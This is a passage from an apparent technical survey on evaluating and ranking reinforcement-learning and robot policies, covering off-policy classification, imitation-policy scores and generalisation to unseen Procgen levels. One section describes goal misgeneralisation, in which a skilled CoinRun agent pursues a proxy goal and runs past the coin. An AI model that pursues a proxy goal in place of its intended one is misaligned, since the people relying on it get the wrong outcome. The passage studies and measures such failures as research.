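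In 2019, Irpan and colleagues had more basic reasons not to use this method for grasping. They assumed no knowledge of π_b, so they could not compute the denominator. Their policies were also deterministic, meaning each always chose the same action in the same situation. With continuous movements, a logged action almost never matches that choice exactly, so the ratio is not well defined.

Another approach is to learn a model of the dynamics from the log and run the new policy inside it. For a robot with a camera, the model has to predict images. Irpan and colleagues, whose task used images of 472 by 472 pixels, regarded sufficiently accurate image prediction as an open research problem.

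They used something that their policies already contained. A Q-function, written Q(s, a), estimates the return from taking action a in state s and continuing with the policy afterwards. Their policies simply chose the action with the highest Q-value. Two older scores also need nothing but a Q-function and a log:

- **Temporal-difference error** is the average of (Q(s, a) − [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)])², where s′ is the next state. It measures whether each estimate agrees with the reward plus the estimate one step later. Lower should be better.
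- **The sum of advantages** adds up, over an episode, the advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − maxₐ′ Q(s, a′), which compares the logged action with the policy's own choice. With later terms discounted, its average estimates the value of the logging policy minus the value of the new one, so lower should again be better.

Irpan and colleagues objected that such scores measure how well the Q-function fits the returns, whereas behaviour depends only on which action has the highest value. Squaring every value of a perfect, all-positive Q-function generally makes its temporal-difference error nonzero. The policy still chooses the same actions, so a good metric should give both versions the same score.

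### From evaluation to classification

An alternative, off-policy classification (OPC), applies to tasks that end in success (return 1) or failure (return 0). It divides all state-action pairs into two classes. A pair is feasible if an optimal policy would still have some chance of success after that action, and catastrophic if even an optimal policy would be certain to fail. Dropping a cup on the floor is catastrophic if the robot cannot reach the floor, while a clumsy first approach is usually feasible. The class depends only on the task, so it is the same for every policy being compared.

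Now let εₜ be the probability that the policy picks a catastrophic action at step t, given that it has made no such mistake before and success is still possible. Let ε be the average of εₜ over the T steps of an episode, and let c be the highest probability that bad luck turns a feasible action into a hopeless state. At each step, the chance of ruining the episode is at most εₜ + c. Adding these chances over all steps gives a failure rate of at most T(ε + c), and therefore

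R ≥ 1 − T(ε + c),

where R is the policy's average return. With 20 steps, no bad luck and ε = 0.01, the policy succeeds at least 80% of the time. With ε = 0.05 the bound is zero, which is no information at all.

A lower ε raises the bound but does not guarantee a higher return. Suppose one policy has a 5% risk of a fatal mistake at each of 20 steps. Its ε is 0.05 and it succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Another policy makes no mistakes until the last step, where it fails 80% of the time. Its ε is 0.04, but it succeeds only 20% of the time. Ranking these two policies by their exact ε values would therefore put the worse one first. The theorem motivates the score, but experiments are needed to show whether it ranks policies well.

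Estimating ε requires examples of catastrophic actions, but the log does not identify any. Every action in a successful episode must have been feasible. When an episode fails, the log does not show which action was catastrophic, or whether success was still possible and the logging policy just failed to achieve it. The log therefore provides positive labels for some state-action pairs and leaves many others unlabelled.

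Positive-unlabelled learning, a technique for classification with incomplete labels, gets around this. If p is the share of feasible pairs, then any quantity f has the overall average

E[f] = p·E[f | feasible] + (1 − p)·E[f | catastrophic].

Moving one term to the other side gives

(1 − p)·E[f | catastrophic] = E[f] − p·E[f | feasible].

We can compute the right-hand side from the log if state-action pairs from successful episodes stand in for feasible pairs. If f is 1 when Q(s, a) exceeds a threshold b and 0 otherwise, the left-hand side is the share of pairs that are catastrophic but that the Q-function classifies as good. This share is the estimate of ε.

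Irpan and colleagues set the remaining unknown, p, to 1 for every task. They argue that ε concerns episodes without any mistake so far, and that an expert in that position would choose only feasible actions. Also, if p is smaller than the share of successful pairs in the log, the best possible OPC score is 0 for every policy, so the metric cannot rank them. In a small tree-shaped test environment, the rank correlation with true return rose steadily as they raised p from 0 to 1.

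Reversing the sign, so that higher is better, gives the two scores:

OPC = p × (share of successful pairs with Q > b) − (share of all pairs with Q > b)

SoftOPC = p × (average Q over successful pairs) − (average Q over all pairs)

OPC sets the threshold b for each policy to the value that gives that policy its highest score. SoftOPC needs no threshold and weights episodes equally, regardless of length.

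With p = 1, neither score is a literal estimate of a mistake rate. A very low threshold always gives an OPC of 0, so the best OPC is never negative and the implied ε is never above zero. If s is the share of successful episodes in the log, SoftOPC equals (1 − s) times the difference between the average Q-value in successes and in failures. Since s is the same for every policy, SoftOPC ranks policies by how much higher their average Q-values are in successful episodes than in failed ones.

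### SoftOPC on a few invented values

Suppose a log contains four one-step episodes, two successful and two failed, and three policies have these Q-values for the logged actions:

| Logged episode | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Success 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Failure 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Failure 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| SoftOPC | 0.225 | 0 | 0.1125 |
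| OPC | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

For A, the average value is 0.70 over the successes and 0.475 over all four episodes, so SoftOPC is 0.225. B has higher values in every episode, but they don't separate successes from failures, so its score is 0.

C's values are exactly half of A's. If that is true of every state and action, A and C always choose the same action and have the same return. OPC correctly gives them the same score, but SoftOPC ranks A higher. Irpan and colleagues found the same weakness in the tree environment, where giving Q-functions different scales made SoftOPC rank them less well but did not affect OPC. Their grasping models all produced values between 0 and 1, which reduces the problem.

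Both scores use the logged actions without accounting for what the new policy would do instead. This assumes that a Q-function which distinguishes good logged actions from bad ones will also select good actions when used as a policy. Irpan and colleagues call it "admittedly a strong assumption" that mistakes on the logged data correlate with mistakes along the policy's own path.

### Grasping in simulation and on real robots

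The main experiments covered all three generalisation failures that Irpan and colleagues had listed. In simulation, a hand-written controller with a 60% success rate collected the training logs, with some random actions mixed in. A model trained on 100,000 of these episodes never became reliable, even on the training objects. Another, trained on 900,000, became reliable on the training objects but generalised poorly to five objects missing from its data. Irpan and colleagues saved 452 policies from the first run and 391 from the second, ran each for 700 episodes per set of objects, and computed the scores on separate logs of 50,000 episodes with the training objects and 10,000 with the new ones.

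Seven of the 15 models in the real-robot test had trained only in simulation, and the other eight had also trained on 2,000 to 5,000 real grasps. The scores came from 4,000 real episodes, 40% of them successful, with objects that did not appear in the final test. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each score and true success. A minus sign in the second column means lower scores should go with better policies.

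| Score | Expected sign | Simulation, training objects | Simulation, new objects | Real robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftOPC | + | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| OPC | + | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Sum of advantages | − | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Temporal-difference error | − | −0.37 | −0.51 | 0.48 |

Lower temporal-difference error tended to go with better performance in simulation but worse performance on the real robot, so choosing the real-robot model with the lowest error would have tended to select a bad one. The reversal may be due to chance, because with 15 models a Spearman correlation must reach about 0.52 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. Either way, there is no sign that the error ranked the real models usefully.

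In simulation, the sum of advantages correlates with true return about as strongly as SoftOPC does, but with the wrong sign. Irpan and colleagues state in an appendix that the policy with the smaller sum is better, so the correlation should be strongly negative. Taken as defined, the score ranked the simulated policies almost backwards. They may have flipped the sign before reporting it, but then their correlation of −0.32 for the video game Pong would have the wrong sign. The sign may be unreliable because a Q-function that overestimates the actions it ranks highest makes the logged actions look poor by comparison, which lowers the sum without improving the policy. Because the sign is unpredictable, the score is of little use to someone who doesn't yet know the true returns.

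### How good was the real-robot ranking?

Among the 15 models, SoftOPC's first choice succeeded in 88.3% of grasps and the best model in 90.7%, so regret@1 was 2.4 percentage points, which is within the noise of 714 trials per model. Testing SoftOPC's top two would have found the best model. The MMRV calculated from the individual results is 0.045. The largest ranking error was near the bottom, where SoftOPC placed a model trained in a plain simulation (16.7%) above one trained in a heavily randomised simulation (34.9%).

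All eight models that had practised on real robots succeeded more often than all seven trained only in simulation. A metric could therefore achieve a high correlation just by separating the two groups. SoftOPC also ranked models within each group, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86 among the seven simulation-only models and about 0.93 among the other eight. The 0.86 figure is the fairer measure of ranking across the gap between simulation and reality, although it is based on only seven models.

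The simulated evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the 843 policies were snapshots of just two training runs. Neighbouring snapshots behave alike, and much of the correlation may reflect progress within a run. Irpan and colleagues reported one correlation coefficient per set of objects and did not separate the policies trained on the small log from those trained on the large one.

Randomness in the environment also weakens the scores. *Off-Policy Classification* (Irpan, 2019), a blog post about the method, lists two assumptions: deterministic dynamics and a success-or-failure outcome. When the tree environment replaced the policy's choice with a random action 60% of the time, OPC's correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.08 and SoftOPC's from 0.51 to 0.18. The correlations fell less in Pong when the previous action was repeated 25% of the time, from 0.72 to 0.66 for OPC and from 0.75 to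 0.58 for SoftOPC.

Irpan and colleagues only sketched an extension to tasks with graded rewards. It would convert the return into a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the policy scored at least 10 points. The method also cannot score policies that have no Q-function, including those that only imitate demonstrations.

Because the log must come from the target setting, SoftOPC could rank the simulation-trained policies only after two other policies had made 4,000 real attempts. It can reuse those attempts to score any number of models, whereas testing all 15 models directly took 10,710 grasps, and each further model would need another 714.

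The effect of a log's quality on the ranking is only partly known. Irpan and colleagues split the real data by the policy that had collected it and found that correlations were slightly worse on data from the weaker policy, which succeeded 28% of the time. They also tried a simulated log from a controller that acted at random 90% of the time. This log covered a wide range of situations, though only 1% of its grasps succeeded. With it, SoftOPC reached 0.94 on the new objects, higher than with the ordinary log. They did not test a narrow log, in which an older policy always does nearly the same thing.

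### When the log covers too little

*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) examined coverage directly but did not test OPC. Its benchmark, DOPE, supplies logs and 10 to 96 policies per task, with each policy's true value measured over at least 1,000 episodes. In one group of tasks, the logs came from agents that had explored widely while learning, and the candidate policies had trained on those same logs. In the other group, the logs came from sources such as human operators, random movement or a single expert, and the candidates had learned separately.

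DOPE uses the same environment for the log and the test, so it measures only the effect of the mismatch between logged and new behaviour. That mismatch alone cut the rank correlation from 0.69 in the first group to 0.25 in the second. No method came close to a perfect ranking in either group.

One of the stronger methods was fitted Q-evaluation, which learns a new Q-function for each candidate policy. For every logged step, it adjusts Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), where π(s′) is the action the candidate would take next. After many passes, the Q-value at the start of an episode estimates the candidate's return. The candidate may choose actions that aren't in the log, and errors in their Q-values spread to earlier steps.

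On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, fitted Q-evaluation's ranking accuracy varied with the logged data, even for the same 11 policies on the same task. Its Spearman correlation was 0.78 with expert data, 0.62 with a mixture of expert and mediocre data, 0.26 with records of a half-trained agent, and −0.11 with random movement. The standard deviations were large, from 0.15 to 0.41. Unlike in the grasping test, wide coverage did not guarantee a good ranking, perhaps because random movement seldom makes a robot run, whereas a random grasp sometimes works.

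The best method also changed from task to task. Importance sampling had the lowest median correlation of the eight methods in the first group (−0.17), yet it reached 0.91 on the task of making a simulated humanoid run. In the second group it came second of five, with 0.23. The methods failed in different ways, too. Where the best learned dynamics model ranked policies badly, it gave them all similar values, while one version of fitted Q-evaluation greatly overestimated the poor ones. Overestimating poor policies is more dangerous for a developer who deploys the top-ranked policy.

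*RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026) has since adapted fitted Q-evaluation to robots with cameras. It uses a pretrained image model to process the pictures and a second model to judge from the final picture whether an episode succeeded. Because the method fits a Q-function for each candidate, it can evaluate imitation policies that have none of their own. On the longest of four sets of simulated tasks, its error in estimated return was 5.63%, against 54.4% for the best method that ran the policies inside a learned video model. These errors do not measure whether either method ranked the policies correctly.

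Importance sampling remains impractical for such data. Deng and colleagues note that robot logs rarely record action probabilities and often mix data from human operators, scripts and earlier policies. Their own estimate starts from the initial scenes in the log, so it will be inaccurate if the robot later starts from different ones.

Labels can also introduce bias. Robots often keep trying until a time limit, and *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) points out that an attempt that ran out of time looks the same in a log as a real failure. This makes the estimated values too low. If the time limit cuts off slow but persistent policies more often than quick ones, it could also change their ranking.

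### Learning from policies that have already faced the test

A company that has deployed several policies knows how they performed, but ordinary off-policy evaluation ignores this information. *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* uses it to train a scoring model. The model takes a sample of logged states, along with the actions a policy would take in them, and outputs a score for that policy. For each pair of policies with known results, training pushes the better one's score above the other's. The method does not use logged rewards or estimate returns.

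In experiments with three simulated walking and running robots, the model learned from 30 policies saved during one training process, then ranked ten others from the same process. Of five methods, it had the best rank correlation on 10 of 12 tasks and the lowest regret@3 on all 12. When the candidates came from three different learning algorithms, it had the best correlation on only 5 tasks and the lowest regret on only 6. These candidates' actions were measurably further from those of the 30 training policies.

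A learned ranking method therefore has its own generalisation problem. It works best on slight revisions of policies the company has already deployed, and less well on new kinds of policy, whose performance is harder to guess.

### Scoring policies that only imitate

Many recent robot policies learn from human demonstrations, without rewards or a Q-function. Developers usually compare these policies by validation loss, which measures how far a policy's predicted actions are from those in demonstrations kept out of training. Li and colleagues had already found, in their work on simulators, that such errors were a weak guide to performance. *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026), a study of robot hands, found a Pearson correlation of 0.08 between a policy's best validation loss and its success at inserting an object it had picked up.

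*Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to averaging, because mean squared error (MSE) counts every moment equally. A robot carrying a bottle across a table can take many equally good paths, so large differences from the demonstration are harmless. A small error while gripping the bottle can ruin the attempt, but gripping takes up only a short part of the recording.

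CI-MSE measures a policy's prediction error only in the parts of a demonstration that decide success, such as a grasp or an insertion. An AI agent watches each demonstration and marks the shortest intervals that decide success. The score smooths the policy's predictions as the real controller would, allows for small differences in timing, and takes the median squared error within the marked intervals.

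Huang and colleagues compared 27 vision-language-action policies in simulation. Lower error should mean higher success, so the ideal Spearman correlation between them is −1. CI-MSE reached −0.87 and ordinary MSE −0.61. The difference was much greater for a developer choosing a single policy. The policy with the lowest CI-MSE was the best of the 27 and succeeded in 53.3% of trials. The policy with the lowest ordinary MSE succeeded in 10.8%, a regret of 42.5 percentage points.

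That second policy had trained on only 20% of the data. Among five policies that differed only in the amount of training data, ordinary MSE had a correlation of +0.90 with success, so it ranked them nearly backwards. CI-MSE did better, with a correlation of −0.70. Both scores perfectly ranked five snapshots of a single training run.

Ranking training snapshots perfectly is weak evidence that a score measures how good a policy is. If success improves steadily during training, any number that falls steadily will rank the snapshots correctly, even one that has nothing to do with the task. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) describes a way to control for the amount of training. The method takes each policy's loss and success rate, subtracts the averages for policies with the same amount of training, and recomputes the correlation. The new correlation shows whether the loss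 can be used to pick the better of two equally trained policies.

### Critical intervals under shift

Huang and colleagues also tested the scores in conditions that differed from training. For a layout shift, they placed objects outside the area used in training. For a visual shift, they changed the background and the table's texture. For a skill shift, they used five tasks absent from the training data. In each case, the demonstrations used for scoring had the same shift as the test. A third score, normalised MSE, adjusts for the size of the movements. Regret is measured in percentage points of success.

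| | Layout: Spearman | Regret@1 | Visual: Spearman | Regret@1 | Skill: Spearman | Regret@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MSE | −0.77 | 0 | −0.68 | 12.50 | −0.36 | 12.00 |
| Normalised MSE | −0.86 | 0 | −0.63 | 32.50 | −0.67 | 0 |
| CI-MSE | −0.88 | 0 | −0.66 | 1.39 | −0.69 | 12.00 |

CI-MSE ranked policies as well under the layout shift as without any shift. Under the visual shift, ordinary MSE had a slightly better correlation, but its top-ranked policy fell nine times as far short of the best policy as CI-MSE's did. Under the skill shift, CI-MSE had the best correlation, but its top-ranked policy was no better than ordinary MSE's, while normalised MSE ranked the best policy first. Huang and colleagues attribute the low correlations under the visual and skill shifts to a floor effect, since many policies hardly ever succeeded. They advise caution in using any of these scores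 for new appearances or skills.

Tests on a real robot arm compared four policies at a time on four tasks, once with unfamiliar objects and once in unfamiliar surroundings. CI-MSE picked the best policy in four of these eight comparisons. Ordinary MSE picked it in two, the average expected from random guessing.

Two of the tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger, had an additional problem because different people recorded the training data and the demonstrations used for scoring. For the charger in unfamiliar surroundings, CI-MSE ranked the worst of the four policies first. That policy's Elo rating was 358 points below the best policy's, which corresponds to losing about 89% of paired comparisons against it. Huang and colleagues suggest that a policy can score poorly because its style of movement differs from the new operator's, but a comparison of only four policies cannot establish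 the cause on its own.

Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, studied the source of the scoring data more systematically. They trained policies on eight simulated two-handed tasks, with ten runs per task, and ranked 12 snapshots of each run. They scored these snapshots on successful human demonstrations, on successful episodes from other policies, and on such episodes with noise added. The rank correlation of validation loss, signed so that 1 is ideal, was 0.52 on the demonstrations, −0.10 on the other policies' episodes and −0.47 on the noisy ones.

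Their own score, RACE, had 0.83, 0.79 and 0.78. It first measures how much successful actions vary in similar situations, and ignores any deviation within that range. It then gives each step a score between 0 and 1 and takes the running product of these scores. This gives less weight to everything after a serious mistake, because by then the robot would be somewhere the recording does not show. If one step in four scores 0.5 and the others score 1, an error at the third step gives running products of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.75. The same error at the first step makes all four products 0.5, so the average is 0.5.

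This experiment changed the source of the recordings but not the task, so it does not show how RACE would rank policies after a change of scene or skill. It does show that this change alone can reverse how validation loss ranks policies, much as temporal-difference error changed sign between simulated and real grasping. A developer cannot detect such a reversal from the scores alone and has to run at least a few of the policies in the target setting and compare the results.

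## Does the order of agents on training levels hold on unseen levels?

A developer who can't run policies in the target setting can sometimes approximate it by holding part of the environment out of training. This is easy with procedurally generated video games, where a program builds each level from a number, the seed, that determines the layout, obstacles, enemies and artwork. There are billions of seeds, so an agent can train on some levels and be tested on others it hasn't seen.

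The best-known collection of such games is Procgen, a set of 16 that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They recommend training an agent on 200 levels of a game at the easy setting, or 500 at the hard one, and then testing it on levels drawn from the full range of seeds.

### Three protocols for generated levels

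When a seed controls everything, Kirk and colleagues point out, the only meaningful choice left to the developer is how many levels the agent trains on. They distinguish three protocols:

- **One level.** The agent trains on a single level and the test covers the full range. Kirk and colleagues found no purely seed-based benchmark that does this, probably because it is so hard.
- **A small set.** This is the Procgen protocol. An agent can do well on the training levels by memorising them and still fail on the rest.
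- **All but a few.** The developer sets some seeds aside for the test and trains on all the others.

Kirk and colleagues consider the last protocol a weak test of generalisation, since it checks for little more than memorisation. They still want the field to adopt it as the standard, because researchers used to test an agent on the same environment it had trained on. Cobbe and colleagues reproduced that practice by training agents on a fixed sequence of levels, as in many classic games. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

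Testing on unseen levels of the 16 published games can't show whether a developer has tuned an algorithm to those games. The organisers of a 2020 competition therefore created four new games to evaluate the entries (*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, 2021).

### What the CoinRun scores show

CoinRun is a Procgen game that predates the collection. The player starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle or a monster. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained nine agents that differed only in their number of training levels. The table shows six of the nine, with each score averaged over five training runs.

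| Training levels | Training levels solved (%) | Unseen levels solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 |

The order of the nine agents mostly reverses on unseen levels, with a Spearman correlation of −0.77 between training scores and unseen-level scores. A developer who chose the agent with the best training score would pick the one trained on 100 levels and lose 23 percentage points on unseen levels.

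This comparison is harsher than most that a developer would make, because each agent's training score comes from its own set of levels, and 100 levels are easier to memorise than 16,000. The reversal also doesn't appear in every game. Cobbe and colleagues ran the same experiment in a maze game, where the correlation is 0.76 across ten agents, and in a harder version of CoinRun with several coins per level, where it is 0.57 across eight. In the harder CoinRun, the agent with unlimited levels came first on both scores, and once the training set was large enough, adding levels raised even the training score. Cobbe and colleagues explain this by suggesting that a varied set of levels works as a curriculum, in which skills learned on some levels help with others.

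A fairer test compares agents that were trained on the same number of levels but differ in some other way. Cobbe and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a larger image-processing network, IMPALA-CNN. For each of the nine training-set sizes, the network with the higher training score also had the higher test score, although the two were practically tied with 100 levels. The order therefore held, but the training scores greatly understated the difference. With 500 levels, the larger network led by 1.3 points in training and by 9.7 on unseen levels. The larger network's training scores were all between 97.7% and 99.4%, so close to the maximum that they were little help in judging which agent was better.

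These nine comparisons all involve the same two networks in one game, so they don't establish that the order usually holds. The order seems least likely to hold for techniques that discourage memorising, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Cobbe and colleagues found that dropout and several similar techniques helped agents trained on 500 levels generalise. They suspect that developers had seldom used these techniques because the benefit isn't visible when agents are tested on their training levels.

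The Procgen experiments extended these results to 16 games. In almost all of them, agents strongly overfitted small training sets, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, still names poor generalisation beyond the training conditions as the main obstacle to using reinforcement learning in the real world.

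### The generalisation gap as a ranking

Researchers often report the generalisation gap, the training average minus the test average, alongside the test score. A smaller gap looks better, but ranking agents by it can give absurd results. Take two invented agents, A and B, and a third that presses buttons at random:

| | Training | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
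| Random | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

A ranks first on training score, B ranks first on test score, and the random agent ranks first on the gap between the two, because it has learned nothing and so its score doesn't drop on the test levels. Similarly, Cobbe and colleagues note that the gap in some Procgen games is small only because agents play badly on both training and test levels.

Raw scores can hide poor play. In Procgen's version of CoinRun, an agent that cannot see the screen still averages about 5 points out of 10. Cobbe and colleagues therefore rescale each return R to (R − R_min)/(R_max − R_min), where R_min is roughly a blind agent's average return and R_max is roughly the best possible return. A CoinRun score of 7.5 then becomes 0.5.

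The gap can also mislead when both agents are good. In the 2018 experiments, the smaller network trained on unlimited levels had a gap of 0.8 points and solved 90.0% of unseen levels. The larger network trained on 4,000 levels had a gap of 1.8 points and solved 95.9%. Ranking by gap would favor the smaller network, even though it failed more than twice as often on unseen levels.

Kirk and colleagues still see a use for the gap between training and test scores. Benchmark games differ greatly from the tasks people eventually want agents to do, so a developer may care less about the test score than about whether performance will hold up in a new environment. A small gap gives some assurance that it will, provided the new environment differs from training in much the same way as the test levels did. They advise ranking agents by test score and using the gap to break ties, or giving the gap more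 weight when predictable performance matters more than a high average.

### When a skilled agent pursues the wrong goal

Two agents can earn the same training score and behave quite differently on unseen levels. In the four-room grid of Weltevrede and colleagues, the agents differed because some had explored more and so become more skilled. An agent can also have all the skills it needs but use them to pursue the wrong goal.

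Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In ordinary levels the coin is always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "run to the right" earn the same reward. They trained an agent on these levels, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged monsters, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but acts as if it were pursuing a different goal from the one rewarded in training. An agent that dies or gets stuck shows a capability failure instead.

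None of the three protocols would distinguish an agent that seeks coins from an equally skilled one that just runs right. They all draw test levels from the same generator as the training levels, and CoinRun's generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end, so the two agents would tie on every unseen level.

Even when coins are placed randomly, the success rate can overstate how well an agent seeks them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels with randomly placed coins, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple script that chose at random among three rightward moves collected 55.50%, because many coins lie on the way. With so many levels, the difference of 3.63 points is too large to be noise, but Armstrong and colleagues think it may come just from the trained agent avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level,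 they found the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

Greater skill can therefore raise an agent's score on these levels even if its goal is no closer to the intended one. A skilled agent that only runs could outrank a less skilled one that seeks the coin, and the average score would not show why.

Armstrong and colleagues reached 71.70% with a proprietary method called ACE. It collects images from 50 of the altered levels and proposes two possible goals, and a person chooses between them. The agent then trains for another 100,000 steps on the altered levels, so its score is not directly comparable with that of an agent with no previous exposure to them.

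### Levels that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define the kind of level that a test needs. They compare the true goal, such as reaching the coin, with a proxy goal, such as reaching the right-hand end:

- A level is **non-distinguishing** if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.
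- A level is **distinguishing** if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than a chosen amount C short of the best possible return on the true goal.

A level with the coin at the right-hand end can't distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that just runs right. Moving the coin doesn't always fix this, because an agent running right will still collect a coin in its path. The script's 55.50% suggests that many of the randomly placed coins lay in its path. A better test would place the coin only where an agent running right would miss it, such as on a high side platform.

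Training may include distinguishing levels, but too few to affect the ranking. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels is distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average training return is within α of the best possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is no larger than ε, training that only finds a policy within ε of the best may produce one that pursues the proxy goal.

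With α = 0.01, a perfect coin-seeker and a perfect runner differ by at most 0.01 in training. If every level in the target setting is distinguishing with C = 0.5, the runner can score more than 0.5 lower than the coin-seeker there. The difference between the agents is unlikely to be detectable from training scores in advance, because scores from repeated training runs in the CoinRun experiments of 2018 had standard deviations of up to about one percentage point, which is as large as the maximum training difference.

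The share of distinguishing levels that an agent needs in training varies by game. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level could cope with coins anywhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested three maze games with a mouse. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, one game needed about 1% distinguishing levels and the other two needed about 10%.

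They also tried training methods that favour levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. They call this shortfall regret. Unlike regret@k, it is measured for one policy on one level. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so it trains on those levels more often. In that game, all these methods produced the intended behaviour when only 1% of the levels distinguished the two goals, and ordinary training did not.

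The order of the training methods changed in a game where a mouse earns reward for opening chests but may learn to hoard keys. ACCEL, one of the regret-based methods, did worse than ordinary training when it estimated the best possible return from the mouse's own past attempts, but it was more robust than ordinary training when it used the exact value. Results from the cheese game alone would have suggested that ACCEL was better in both cases.

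A level that separates two possible goals may not rule out a third. The CoinRun agent might have been running towards the wall instead of simply to the right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it reached it. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and a coin's presence made no noticeable difference. A metric based on the critic would therefore have identified a goal that the policy didn't follow.

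A developer without a specific proxy goal to test can search for levels on which an agent fails. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's training log to build a model that predicts which test conditions will cause failures, then checks the most promising ones in a simulator. In three tasks, its best version found on average between 22% and 79% more new failures than the strongest alternative with the same number of simulator runs. Because the search targets one agent's failures, using them to compare it with other agents would bias the comparison against it.

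Xu and colleagues also found that a training log does not always reflect how good the final agent is, because the agent may have improved since its behavior was logged. In a parking task, they reran 4,547 logged conditions with the finished agent. The outcome changed in 91 of them, mostly from failure to success, and the failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%. Comparing two agents by their logs could therefore put them in the wrong order even on the training levels.

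### Performance over time

All the scores so far average over a batch of episodes, which works if conditions stay the same. Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, argue that the average can mislead if conditions get worse while an agent is in use. They imagine three agents with the same average return of 10. The first stays level, the second declines slowly, and the third starts highest but finishes lowest. Someone who plans to run an agent for a long time should avoid the third, but the average doesn't distinguish it from the other two.

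They propose two procedures. If the experimenter can control the shift, the experimenter runs each agent with and without it, using the same random seeds. The shift begins halfway through each shifted run, and the experimenter adds up the difference in return from then on. The agent with the smallest total loss ranks first. If the shift comes at unpredictable times, the experimenter fits a trend to each agent's returns and forecasts the next 100 episodes. One agent ranks significantly above another only if its forecast is higher and the 99% prediction intervals don't overlap.

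Fujimoto and colleagues tested both procedures on Atari games, using ready-made agents trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C. To create the shift, they made small changes to the screen image, calculated to mislead the agent. Without these attacks, PPO scored higher in every game. Under constant attack, it generally did no better than A2C, and in some games, such as Space Invaders, it did much worse. When the attacks came at random, PPO again had higher forecasts, but its intervals overlapped with A2C's in every game except Pong. Which agent looked better depended on both the type of shift and how often it occurred.

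Ranking by total loss has the same weakness as ranking by the generalisation gap. An agent whose return falls from 20 to 12 loses more than one whose return falls from 10 to 9, but is still the better agent afterwards. A random agent would lose almost nothing and could rank first. Total loss is useful for measuring how sensitive an agent is to a shift, but a developer choosing between agents also has to compare their returns after the shift.

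## What happens to a ranking when only the observations change?

Small changes to the screen eliminated PPO's lead over A2C in Atari experiments by Fujimoto and colleagues, although the rules of the games stayed the same. This is an observation shift, in which the agent's view changes but the task and its physics don't. The same thing happens to a robot when someone repaints the table, switches on a lamp or knocks the camera. The same movements would usually still succeed, yet some policies fail completely while others perform almost as well as before.

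### Features that merely accompany reward

Training strengthens any link between image and action that brings reward, even if the image feature is irrelevant to the task. Hansen and Wang (2020), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, found that agents tended to rely on features such as shadows, which may correlate with reward in training but be absent in the test. Researchers call this observational overfitting.

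Changing only the observations can reverse a ranking, as an invented example shows. A robot must push a cube that lies on its left or its right, and during training a lamp always casts a large shadow on the same side as the cube. Policy A locates the cube itself and picks the correct side 95% of the time. Policy B relies on the shadow, which is easier to detect, and is always correct. If someone moves the lamp so that the shadow falls on either side at random, A still scores 95% but B drops to 50%. The test with unaltered images ranked B first, and more trials under the original lighting would have confirmed that ranking.

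Moving the camera, unlike repainting the table, changes where objects appear in the image. A policy that has learned a fixed link between image positions and arm movements will therefore reach for the wrong place.

### Does the altered image still contain the answer?

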